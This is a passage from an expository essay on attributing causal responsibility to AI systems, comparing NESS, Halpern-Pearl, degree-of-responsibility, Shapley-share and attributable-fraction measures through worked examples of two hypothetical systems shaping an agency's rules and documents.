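The waiting draft is a harder case because System B's draft in the folder, together with the committee's willingness to adopt it, also looks like a sufficient set. An unread draft would then count as a cause of the rule. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, raises this objection with an example that Wright had discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning seems to pass the test. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that poisoned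 tea guarantees her death without this addition, since she either lives long enough to die of the poison or is already dead. If the addition is needed, he sees no obvious place to stop, because the set might also have to state that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. He thinks the underlying problem is that the test does not define "sufficient".

Beckers supplies one by writing each case as a set of equations that state what produces what. The waiting draft needs three:

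- the committee adopts System A's draft if System A submitted one;
- the committee adopts System B's draft if System B submitted one and the committee has not adopted System A's;
- the rule exists if the committee adopted either draft.

A set of facts is sufficient for a result only if the equation for that result yields it whatever values the other variables take. A cause must lead to the outcome through a chain of steps that are each sufficient in this sense. System A's submission is a cause of the rule because it led to the adoption of System A's draft, which produced the rule. System B's submission is not a cause, because it could have worked only through the adoption of System B's draft, which never happened.

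This version still has an odd consequence. If System A had submitted nothing, its silence would count as a cause of the rule, because it would have led the committee to System B's draft. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition that the alternative must not produce the outcome along the same route or part of it. System A's submission leads to the rule through one variable, whether the committee adopted System A's draft. Its silence would lead there through that variable and a second one, whether the committee adopted System B's draft. The submission meets the condition because silence would have needed the extra step, but silence does not meet it, since submitting would have produced the rule along part of silence's route.

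### Holding other facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead keep the but-for test and apply it while holding some of the other facts fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of their definition. All three require that the candidate cause and the outcome actually occurred, and that the candidate cause contains nothing superfluous. Without the second requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

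Under the original 2001 definition, the investigator may suppose that other facts were different. In the case of the two recommendations, the investigator can suppose that System B recommended nothing. The rule then depends on System A, so System A is a cause. System B is also a cause, because the rule depends on it if System A is supposed to have recommended nothing.

In the case of the waiting draft, System A is a cause because the rule would depend on its draft if System B had submitted nothing. This test alone would also make System B a cause, since the rule would depend on System B's draft if System A had submitted nothing. The method therefore also requires that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome still occurs when the investigator restores any of the facts on the candidate's route to their actual values. The committee did not actually adopt System B's draft. If the investigator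 restores that fact while still supposing that System A submitted nothing, there is no rule, so System B is not a cause.

Letting an investigator suppose different facts can produce strange results. Halpern cites an election won by 17 votes to 2, in which only the 17 votes for the winner count as causes of the victory. If the ballot also has a third candidate, who receives no votes, the two votes for the loser become causes too. The investigator can suppose that eight of the winner's supporters voted for the third candidate, so that the winner leads the third candidate by 9 to 8. If one of the loser's two supporters then switched to the third candidate, those two candidates would tie. A 2005 update to the definition fixed other problems but not this one.

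Halpern's modified definition allows the investigator to hold facts only at the values they actually had, which changes the verdict on the two recommendations. If System B's recommendation is held in place, removing System A makes no difference, and vice versa. Removing both eliminates the rule, and both removals are needed, so the pair is the cause and each system is only part of it. If the committee had required both recommendations, each would have been a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes two situations that the original treats alike.

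In the case of the waiting draft, the investigator assumes that the committee still does not adopt System B's draft, then imagines System A absent. There would then be no rule, so System A is a cause by itself. No similar test shows System B to be a cause, because the committee would have adopted System A's draft whatever System B did.

### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions give a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend the original definition to a number:

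**degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)**

Here *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the candidate. If the candidate is not a cause, the degree is zero.

They illustrate it with eleven voters. If all eleven choose the same candidate, one person's vote becomes decisive only after five others have switched, making the count 6–5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six majority voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five on the losing side have a degree of 0.

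For the two recommendations, the rule depends on System A only if System B's recommendation is withdrawn. That is one change, so each system has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. For the waiting draft, System B's degree is 0. System A's degree is 1 if the investigator may hold fixed the committee's failure to adopt System B's draft, since no fact then has to change. But this means imagining a committee that has only System B's draft in front of it and ignores it, against its known habits. Chockler and Halpern allow the modeller to rule out such unreasonable situations. If this one is ruled out, System B's submission has to change instead, and System A's degree falls to 1/2.

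These degrees are not shares of the outcome, since the eleven degrees in the unanimous vote add up to 11/6 and the six in the close vote add up to 6. Shares that always sum to the whole need another method, such as the Shapley share, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. The formula also does not fit the modified definition. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) point out in *HANSARD* that *k* counts facts moved away from their actual values, which the modified definition does not permit.

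### Removing systems together

If removing either system alone changes nothing, an investigator can remove both. Sardianos and colleagues build a measure on this idea for harm that several AI agents produce together. The effect of a group is the drop in the probability of the outcome when the investigator removes the whole group and lets everyone else react. They then compare the joint effect with the effects of removing the members one at a time:

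**group measure = (joint effect − sum of single effects) / joint effect**

For the two recommendations, each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the measure is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the committee had needed both recommendations, each single effect would be 1, and the measure would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 means that the group was decisive but no member was decisive alone.

The waiting draft also gives a value of 1, because the committee would have had no rule only if both drafts were missing. The measure detects that the systems could replace each other, but it doesn't identify which one produced the rule. It has to be combined with one of the tests for causes, which do separate the cases:

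| Test | Two recommendations | A's draft adopted, B's waiting |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| NESS, as Beckers formalises it | Both are causes | Only A is a cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Both are causes | Only A is a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | The pair is the cause | Only A is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | A: 1 or 1/2; B: 0 |
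| Group measure | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

The same calculation works for counts. At the agency, 250 procedures would differ if System A and its rivals were all removed, and 60 would differ if only System A were removed. None would differ if only the rivals were removed, assuming that they had no influence while System A was in use. The group measure for System A and its rivals is (250 − 60 − 0) / 250, or 0.76.

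Sardianos and colleagues warn against attributing the remaining 0.24 to individual systems, because the measure compares two ways of removing systems and does not divide the outcome among them. The measure has no lower limit and is undefined when the joint effect is zero or negative.

They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the measure or studied how it behaves when some members are interchangeable and others are indispensable. Suppose, for example, the committee needed a recommendation from System A or System B, and a cost estimate from System C. Removing System A or System B alone changes nothing, but removing System C alone eliminates the rule, as does removing all three. The measure is then (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, the same value as for systems that do not interact, even though A and B were fully redundant.

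A large joint effect does not show that every member of the group contributed. Adding an idle fourth system to A and B, for example, would leave the joint effect at 1. The Halpern-Pearl definitions solve this by excluding superfluous members, which leaves the smallest groups that make a difference. Finding these groups can take many tests, since even ten systems form 1,023 possible groups.

Sardianos and colleagues estimate the effects by replaying a recorded run with some agents removed. They concede that this may be impossible for a closed model whose provider changes it without notice. Replay is harder still if the system no longer runs, and nobody can replay a committee of people. Investigators then have to estimate the group effects from evidence about what the members would have done, such as minutes, correspondence and interviews.

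### Where the definitions run into trouble

All of these formal tests depend on a causal model, and people can disagree about which model to use. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause. But if the model also records whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each is a cause by itself. If the model instead records only whether there was a match without lightning, the lightning is the sole cause and the match is not even part of a cause. Similarly, an investigator could make System A the only cause of the committee's rule by adding a variable for "System B recommended the rule and System A did not". System A's developer might object to this, but Halpern regards the sensitivity as an advantage because the variables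 should reflect what people care about.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the values the variables could have taken. Halpern imagines two companies that pour 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The larger polluter is a cause under every version of the definition. Under the original definition, the smaller one is a cause only if the larger could have released some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, so it is not a cause if the larger could only have released all 100 kilograms or none.

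Halpern argues that using a causal model to define causes is not circular, because the equations describe what would happen if someone intervened, not what caused a particular event. He adds that people usually agree on the equations. When they disagree, he thinks it is better to argue openly about which model fits the world than about the word "cause". An investigator who is unsure which model is right can give each one a probability. Suppose it is equally likely that the committee never saw System A's recommendation, that either recommendation alone was enough, and that the committee needed both. System A's degrees of responsibility in these cases are 0, 1/2 and 1, so the expected degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as this expected degree, taking the probabilities from what the agent believed before acting.

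This reply is convincing for a committee with nine members and a set of minutes, but much less so for an outcome such as how often a word is used across a whole language, where nobody could confidently write down the equations.

People who agreed on the model would still disagree about definitions. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and he describes a case that all three versions of his own get wrong. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because if the poison is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. But there would have been no poison without the antidote. The case of a retired AI system could have the same structure if the system caught errors that staff made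 only because they had come to rely on it. Halpern's remedy is to exclude comparisons with abnormal situations, such as one where the assassin uses poison even though there is no antidote. This gives the expected answer, but people can disagree about which situations are abnormal.

A further objection is that the definitions are better at establishing whether something was a cause than how much it contributed. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, note that work on multiagent systems typically treats responsibility as all or nothing, and they propose ways to measure its amount. But different measures can give different results. Suppose that one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. On one measure, the smaller bloc's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because a single change to how the larger bloc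 votes can make the smaller one decisive. Halpern also considers counting how many of the possible changes would make it decisive. Only three of the eight possible changes would, so its degree of responsibility falls to 3/8.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also accounts for how reliable each cause is. Its examples involve a desert traveller with two enemies, one who poisons and one who shoots. A yes-or-no test gives a score of 1 to the enemy whose method killed the traveller. The paper's measure gives 1/2 to the shooter, whose method was certain to work, and 5/24 to the poisoner, whose cyanide was unreliable.

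The choice of definition can greatly affect how much responsibility each party bears. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested the modified definition in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. The definition frequently violated two properties that the paper argues a definition should have. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the attribution method.

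For many outcomes, though, a yes-or-no answer is enough. An investigator can apply the test to each of the agency's 1,000 procedures and count those that System A helped to cause, without deciding whether its responsibility for any one procedure is 1/2 or 3/8. Counting works only when the outcome consists of separate items.

Evidence is mixed on whether the formal measures match human judgment. In a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, people assigned responsibility to members of groups in a triangle-counting game. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the participants' answers better than either a simple counterfactual model or a "matching" model, which rates people by how far off their own count was. Later experiments by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggested that people also consider how many ways a contribution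 could have become decisive. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared human judgments with formal models for sequences of decisions by several agents. Sardianos and colleagues cite that study as finding no formal measure that consistently matched what people said.

One reason may be that people consider more than causes. A model by Tenenbaum, Gerstenberg and colleagues treats a judgment of responsibility as the product of two processes, inferring someone's character and assessing their causal role. *AUDITA* (2026) attributes failures in systems of several AI agents and measures its errors against Chockler and Halpern's degrees, adjusted for whether an agent breached a duty. Its error was 0.408 with causation alone and 0.170 with duties included. Some of that improvement is expected because the adjusted degrees also include duties, but the difference shows how far a purely causal score can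 be from a judgment of fault. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks people about responsibility and blame in separate questions.

A purely causal measure therefore need not match everything people mean by responsibility. System A's character is irrelevant here, and duties belong to the question of who must answer for a procedure. Intuition still matters, though, because defenders of these definitions justify them largely by showing that they give sensible answers in cases such as the poisoned tea. The tests are best supported where their results match each other and almost everyone's intuition, as in the case of the waiting draft. The symmetric case is less settled because the definitions differ on whether each system is a cause or only part of one.

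### When nothing would be different

A retired system may have helped cause today's conditions even if its developer truthfully reports that nothing would be different today had the system never existed. In the case of the waiting draft, System A produced the committee's rule, although the rule would exist today without it. If System B's draft would not have been ready until a year later, System A also brought the rule forward by a year, which a comparison of today's rulebooks would miss.

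The developers of Systems A and B could each correctly report that their own system's share in the rule was zero, because the other system's recommendation would have been enough. A reader who added up these shares would wrongly conclude that AI had nothing to do with the rule. An investigator who finds a share of zero should therefore check what would have taken the system's place. If the substitute was another AI system, the investigator should do a second calculation that removes both.

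In the agency's case, System A could have a counterfactual share of 6% and still have caused all 400 of the procedures it drafted. The 6% is little help to someone who has just found a dangerous mistake in one of the 340 procedures that a rival would have matched. The rival might have made the same mistake, but System A wrote the procedure, so its other 399 drafts are the ones to check for more mistakes.

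## Dividing an outcome into shares

Counts of the procedures each system helped to cause can add up to more procedures than the agency has, because two systems may have helped to cause the same one. People dividing a bill or comparing the systems' influence usually want shares that add up to the whole, as in "30% of this is due to System A". Such a percentage has a clear meaning when the effects of different causes simply add up, but when the causes interact, it has several possible meanings, which can give very different numbers.

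### Bricks, mortar and forces

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, we can't sensibly judge who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin concludes that when several causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can assign a quantity to each of them. For the same reason, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

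In physics, it sometimes makes sense to ask how much of an outcome is due to each cause. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, which dates from 1988, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. Suppose they pull in the same direction, and that gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 6 metres per second squared and electricity alone by 4, for a total of 10. Gravity adds 6 whether or not the electrical force is there, so its share is 60%.

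Two causes are additive when each one has the same effect with or without the other:

**effect of A when B is present = effect of A when B is absent**

Causes interact when this equation fails. Genes and environment are an extreme case, since a plant missing either one would not grow.

Biologists often get around the difficulty by asking about a population instead of an individual. They use analysis of variance, which divides the differences between individuals among the factors that vary. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, adapts an example of Sober's in which a farmer grows three strains of corn with three fertilisers. Changing the strain alters a plant's height by at most 10 cm, and changing the fertiliser by up to 60 cm. The squared deviations from the average add up to 150 for the strains and 5,400 for the fertilisers, so fertiliser accounts for 97%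 of the variation.

Lewontin objects that such a figure describes only the population sampled. If every plant had received the same fertiliser, fertiliser would account for none of the variation, however much the plants needed it. Likewise, if every office of an agency used System A, we could learn nothing about its effect by comparing the offices, even if it had written half of their documents. Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. The plants' heights can vary more than before if all the plants are grown in one environment where the strains differ unusually strongly.

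He makes one exception, for additive causes, as in the corn example. He suspects this is why researchers assume additivity so often, and he rejects their usual justifications, including that the measured interaction is small. A narrow range of conditions can hide a large interaction, so two AI systems that seemed independent when few people used them may not have stayed independent.

### Two systems and 600 documents

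An invented example shows how far the possible answers can differ. An agency has 600 documents in a particular style, with a boxed summary and numbered recommendations. Systems A and B, which the agency has since retired, both wrote in this style, and staff copied it. Suppose that investigators somehow know how many such documents there would be today in four situations:

| Systems that the agency used | Documents in the style |
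|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| System A alone | 300 |
| System B alone | 250 |
| Both | 600 |

Of the agency's 600 documents, 100 would exist without either system, so the two together account for 500. System A alone would have added 200, and System B alone would have added 150. If their effects were additive, the agency would have 100 + 200 + 150 = 450 documents. It has 150 more than that, perhaps because staff adopted the style as a standard only after seeing it in two places.

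System A's leave-one-out effect is the number of documents that would disappear if System A alone were absent, 600 − 250 = 350. Its first-in effect is the number it adds when the other contributor is absent, 300 − 100 = 200. With two contributors, its Shapley share is the average of these two effects, 275.

| Measure | System A | System B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in effect | 200 | 150 | 350 |
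| Leave-one-out effect | 350 | 300 | 650 |
| Shapley share | 275 | 225 | 500 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the 500 documents that need explaining. The leave-one-out effects count the 150 extra documents twice, since removing either system removes all of them, and the first-in effects don't count them at all. The Shapley shares assign 75 of them to each system.

The sum of the leave-one-out effects can also be too small. If the two systems had largely duplicated each other, so that the agency had only 350 documents with both, removing System A would reduce the total by 100 and removing System B would reduce it by 50. That leaves 100 of the 250 documents they jointly account for unassigned. The extreme case is the hospital rule that either of two recommendations would have produced. Both leave-one-out effects are 0, both first-in effects are 1, and each system's Shapley share is 1/2.

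The right measure depends on the question. If the agency would still have had System B without System A, System A's counterfactual share is 350/600, or 58%. Climate modellers measure this kind of effect when they run a simulation with one influence left out, as do machine-learning researchers when they retrain a model without some of its data. If the agency would not have had System B either, the first-in effect is what System A would have achieved alone. The Shapley share of 275 is useful for dividing the total but not for predicting the effect of removing a system, because no removal would reduce the number of documents by 275.

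Whether the two systems reinforced each other also depends on how one measures their effects. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, points out that anyone who prefers ratios to differences can apply the same calculation to logarithms. In ratio terms, System A triples the number of documents and System B multiplies it by 2.5, so independent effects would produce 100 × 3 × 2.5 = 750. The actual 600 is more than additive effects would produce but less than multiplicative effects would. Differences are the right measure for dividing a number of documents into shares, because documents add up and ratios don't. But a report that says only that the systems "amplified each other" omits the important qualification that this is true for differences and not for ratios.

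### Percentages that pass 100

Leave-one-out effects mislead when people treat them as shares of a total. System A's counterfactual share is 58% and System B's is 50%, which add up to 108% even before counting the 100 documents that would exist anyway. A reader who sees only the first figure might wrongly conclude that at most 42% is left for System B and everything else.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. They use a measure called the attributable fraction, which has the same form as the counterfactual share:

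**attributable fraction = (risk in the whole population − risk in unexposed people) / risk in the whole population**

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that when researchers calculate the fraction for one risk factor at a time, the results usually add up to more than 100%. A heart attack that needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, for example, counts in full under each. Some people have nevertheless subtracted such fractions from 100%, claiming that 75% of breast cancer is unexplained because the major known risk factors are estimated to account for about 25%.

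A large attributable fraction may also result only from a broad definition. Levine notes that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, it could have an attributable fraction of 100%, which would explain nothing. An investigator who defined the stopped system as "any software that the agency used" could get a similarly uninformative result.

Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing up causality is meaningless when several forces jointly determine the outcome. She thinks the attributable fraction can estimate how much disease would disappear, but only if someone can specify an intervention that removes the risk and changes nothing else. For example, ending obesity through diet would affect mortality differently from ending it through liposuction. Her argument supports leave-one-out effects over Shapley shares, provided the investigator can describe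 how the system came to be absent.

### What the Shapley share assumes

Lloyd Shapley introduced his method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. The contributors join one at a time, and each receives credit for the change it makes by joining. A contributor's Shapley share is its average credit over every possible order. Two contributors can join in two orders, three in six, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

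Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, adapt the method to explain one observed change, such as a sudden rise in a company's revenue. They start from the actual outcome and ask what it would have been if some of the inputs had kept their values from an earlier reference date. They list four axioms that the scores should satisfy, and show that the Shapley average satisfies all of them:

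- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with every input at its reference value.
- Irrelevance: an input that makes no difference, whatever the others are doing, scores zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination have equal scores.
- Approximation: for any group of inputs, the sum of the scores comes as close as possible to the effect of changing the whole group, given a certain way of weighting the groups.

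Shapley's own list had an additivity axiom in place of the last one. It requires each contributor's share of two outcomes added together to equal the sum of its shares in each.

Irrelevance comes closest to a claim about causes, because it links a score of zero to having no effect. Efficiency is a bookkeeping rule. The claim that the two systems together account for 500 documents is causal, but nothing about causes requires their separate scores to add up to 500. Symmetry is a fairness rule that gives equal scores to contributors with the same effects. Approximation is a choice about which errors matter most. In the documents example, the scores should be as close as possible to the leave-one-out effects of 350 and 300 while still adding up to 500. With equal weights, this means subtracting 75 from each, which gives 275 and 225.

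These rules can give sensible results where leave-one-out effects fail. Sharma and colleagues describe a computer system that crashes if its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs switch on, adding 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load, and the system crashes. Removing any one input would not have prevented the crash, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for the largest input, which could cause a crash by itself, and 1/6 for each of the others, which could cause one only together.

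But the rules depend only on what the outcome would be in each combination, not on how it came about. In the waiting-draft case, for example, System A and System B each have a Shapley share of 1/2, although the committee never used System B's draft. An investigator who wants to credit only actual causes has to identify them before dividing the outcome.

The shares also depend on what counts as a separate contributor. Suppose System B consisted of two products, a drafting model and a formatting tool, and neither had any effect without the other. All four document counts would stay the same. But with three contributors, System A joins after the whole of System B in a third of the orders instead of half, so its Shapley share falls from 275 to 250. Developers could therefore change each other's shares by splitting a product in two or merging two products.

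Averaging over orders also partly answers Lewontin's complaint about local results, but only by fixing the weights in advance. Suppose the four figures were averages for four kinds of office. If half of the offices had System B, whether or not they had System A, then System A's average effect would be 275, the same as its Shapley share. If nine in ten had System B, the average effect would be 335. Shapley's formula always gives equal weight to offices with and without System B, whatever their actual proportions, so the share is stable but doesn't reflect the agency's actual mix of offices.

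Sharma and colleagues point out that their scores add up to the change that the inputs explain, which can differ from the observed change because of chance differences between the two dates. They recommend choosing a reference date that is as similar as possible, such as the same day of the previous week.

### Smoking and asbestos

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, published in June, apply similar reasoning to a single case of illness. A worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer. How much of the responsibility belongs to each? Their figures come from a study in Norway, which gives the risk of lung cancer for four groups:

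| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Write *r* for the risk in each group. Their formula for smoking is:

**smoking's share = (r both + r smoking − r asbestos − r neither) / (2 × r both)**

This gives (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / 9.02, or 51.77%, for smoking. Swapping smoking and asbestos in the formula gives 45.57% for asbestos. The remaining 2.66% is the background risk, 0.12 / 4.51, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the worker's vulnerability and other unmeasured factors.

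The formula is the two-cause Shapley share divided by the total risk. Smoking raises the risk by 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 percentage points when it comes first and by 4.51 − 0.67 = 3.84 points when it comes after asbestos. The average is 2.335 points, and 2.335 / 4.51 is again 51.77%. In the documents example, the same formula gives System A (600 + 300 − 250 − 100) / 1,200, or 45.8%, which is 275 of the 600 documents. The leave-one-out shares for the worker's cancer would be 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos, which add up to 164%.

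Luo and colleagues reach the formula by another route, which shows more clearly what the percentages mean. They divide workers who would develop cancer after both exposures into five types, and state how much responsibility each exposure bears for each type:

| Type of worker | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Develops cancer only with both exposures | 50% | 50% |
| Develops cancer only if he smokes | 100% | 0% |
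| Develops cancer only with asbestos | 0% | 100% |
| Develops cancer with either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Develops cancer in any case | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can tell which type a given worker is, so the published share is an average over the types, weighted by each type's probability for a worker with both exposures and cancer. Under this rule, smoking's share of the responsibility for a particular worker's cancer is 100%, 50% or 0%, so no worker has a share of 51.77%.

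The four risks do not determine how common each type is. They show only that workers who needed both exposures make up between 66.74% and 78.94% of the cases. The average is still exact, because the unknown part cancels out. If one more case belongs to the "either exposure" type, there must also be one more of the "both exposures" type and one fewer of each type that responds to a single exposure. Smoking's total then gains half a case from each of the first two types and loses a whole case from the type that responds only to smoking, so it stays the same.

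One of the three assumptions behind the result is that there is no confounding, so people with different exposures would have had similar risks if their exposures had been the same. For the two AI systems, this would fail if the agency had given both to offices that already liked the style. Another assumption is that neither exposure ever protects anyone from cancer. For documents, this means that System A never displaced a document that would otherwise have been in the style, which would fail if staff threw away their own drafts when System A's arrived. The Shapley share could still be calculated from the totals, but it would no longer be the average of the shares that the rule in the table assigns for each document.

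The remaining assumption, that active causes share responsibility equally, is a choice. Luo and colleagues try three other rules on the same data:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| More weight on the worker's vulnerability | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| More weight on smoking | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
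| More weight on the workplace | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

Two of the rules give ranges because the unknown part no longer cancels. Smoking ranks above asbestos under three rules and below it under the fourth, and no further data about cancer could show which rule is right. A ranking can still be the same under every rule when the difference in effects is large. When Luo and colleagues replaced the risk from asbestos alone with an invented figure of 4%, asbestos ranked above smoking under all four rules.

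Courts sometimes reject proportional shares. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a British case about the cancer mesothelioma, in which asbestos exposure at work had raised the risk to about 1.18 times the background level. On those figures, the leave-one-out share of the workplace exposure is about 15%. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court assigned the workplace exposure full responsibility because it had materially increased the risk. Advertisers commonly use an equally blunt rule, crediting a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer clicked.

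### Whether causation comes in degrees

Northcott thinks the strength of a cause has a definite value even when causes interact. He defines it as the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome if some alternative replaced the cause and everything else stayed the same. The value depends on the outcome measured, the background conditions and the alternative. In his corn example, the best strain with the best fertiliser grows to 145 cm. It would not have grown without genes or in interstellar space, so with those alternatives genes and environment each have a strength of 145 cm. Compared with the other strains and fertilisers available to the farmer, the genes made a difference of 7.5 cm on average and the fertiliser 45 cm.

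Northcott is replying to Sober, who concluded that different sciences apportion responsibility in different ways. He argues that physics and biology can use the same formula and differ only in the alternatives they choose. But he gives up the idea that the strengths of the causes must sum to the total. In an invented table of earnings, white college graduates earn seven units, while white people without a college education and black college graduates would each earn three. College and race therefore each make a difference of four units, and together these add up to eight, more than the seven earned. Northcott says it is a mistake to imagine a fixed amount of causal credit to be divided among the causes. His position is compatible with most of what Lewontin said, since it measures each cause without dividing the outcome between them.

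Other philosophers disagree about what a degree would measure. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, holds that causation is all or nothing but that causes can contribute to it in different degrees. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree and Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to surrounding it, but it is odd to say that she surrounds it more than Bob does. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness may have contributed more than the rain to a crash, although neither caused it more than the other did.

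Kaiserman distinguishes contributing more to an outcome from two other things people mean by "more of a cause". One is causing a larger part of the outcome, as when one company's breach of contract costs someone £400 and another's costs £100. The other is making a larger difference to the outcome. His example of contribution is a committee that votes unanimously not to replace faulty equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each. Kaiserman thinks the chair contributed more, even though the injury has no parts to divide and no single member could have changed the result.

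The chair cast 40% of the votes, but the Shapley method gives the chair a 50% share, because the chair's votes complete the majority in half of the possible orders. Each of the others gets about 17%. Few people would dispute that the chair contributed more, but that intuition does not help to choose between 40% and 50%.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation or contribution comes in degrees in particular cases. They accept that one can call smoking a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a whole population. For particular events, they propose asking how much of the outcome each party caused. In an example they take from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, several people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid reaches the water, but all except a single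 drop of another's evaporates. The first person is more to blame because he caused more pollution, and we don't need to add that he was "more of a cause" of it.

This works well for the lake because litres add up, like bricks. It works less well for the 600 documents. System A caused 200 of them if we count those it would have added by itself, and 350 if we count those that would be missing without it. The 150 documents that depended on both systems are the problem that Lewontin described, and replacing "more of a cause" with "caused more" doesn't solve it. The lake would raise the same difficulty if two people released chemicals that were harmless until they mixed. The proposal is sufficient for quantities only when the causes are additive, or when the question is who produced which items.

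The shares also depend on which outcome the investigator measures. Baron and colleagues describe a bankrupt company that lost a million dollars through one director's actions and a hundred thousand through another's, so the first director caused ten times as much of the loss. Northcott, writing about the Battle of Waterloo, assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have defeated Napoleon alone, so each army made the whole difference between victory and defeat, however many soldiers it sent. By the same argument, if the company could have survived either loss alone, the two directors made equal differences to the bankruptcy. The ten-to-one ratio for the money does not conflict with the one-to-one ratio for the bankruptcy, because they concern different outcomes.

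Baron and colleagues accept that it makes no sense to say someone caused more of an event that has no parts, such as a death. A degree of causation would have to be calculated from some other graded fact, such as how negligent each person was or how close each action came to being necessary, so they suggest using the relevant fact directly. If System A's recommendation raised the probability of the hospital rule from 20% to 80%, an investigator can report those two numbers. Calling System A "60% of the cause" would add no information and would suggest that something else was the other 40%.

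They also argue that no overall degree could exist. In their own paper, one author might have had the idea, another put in the most hours and a third written most of the words. Combining such rankings into one resembles combining voters' preferences, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of doing that can satisfy four reasonable conditions:

- it works for any set of rankings;
- it ranks one option above another if every ranking does;
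- it compares two options without regard to any third;
- it does not always follow a single one of the rankings.

The argument is persuasive against a single ranking of everything that contributed to an outcome, but less so against someone who picks one measure for one purpose and says which one. Kaiserman has suggested that people may be measuring different things when they call something "more of a cause", and that no measure is better than the others except for a particular purpose. Baron and colleagues reply that there is then little reason to call them all degrees of causation. Both sides accept the underlying quantities, so the remaining disagreement is partly about words.

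Psychological experiments offer only weak support for the idea that causation comes in degrees. Participants who rate how strongly they agree that one thing caused another often choose the middle of the scale. Baron and colleagues cite work by O'Neill and others that found people who gave middling ratings were less confident in them, so the ratings may express doubt about whether something was a cause at all.

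A percentage for an indivisible event can still have a definite meaning if it refers to something other than a part of the event. "30% of the hospital rule is due to System A" might mean that there is a 30% probability that the rule would not exist without System A. It might also loosely describe many similar events. If fifty hospitals have such rules, and fifteen of the rules would not exist without System A, then 30% is System A's leave-one-out share of the rules. System B's share of the same rules could still be 90%, because some of the fifteen may have needed both systems.

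## How the share changes after the system stops

A share is correct for only one date. When the agency retired System A, the system had drafted 400 of the 1,000 procedures in force, so its origin share was 40%. In a world with no comparable AI, 250 of those procedures would not have existed, so its counterfactual share was 25%. Both figures were out of date five years later.

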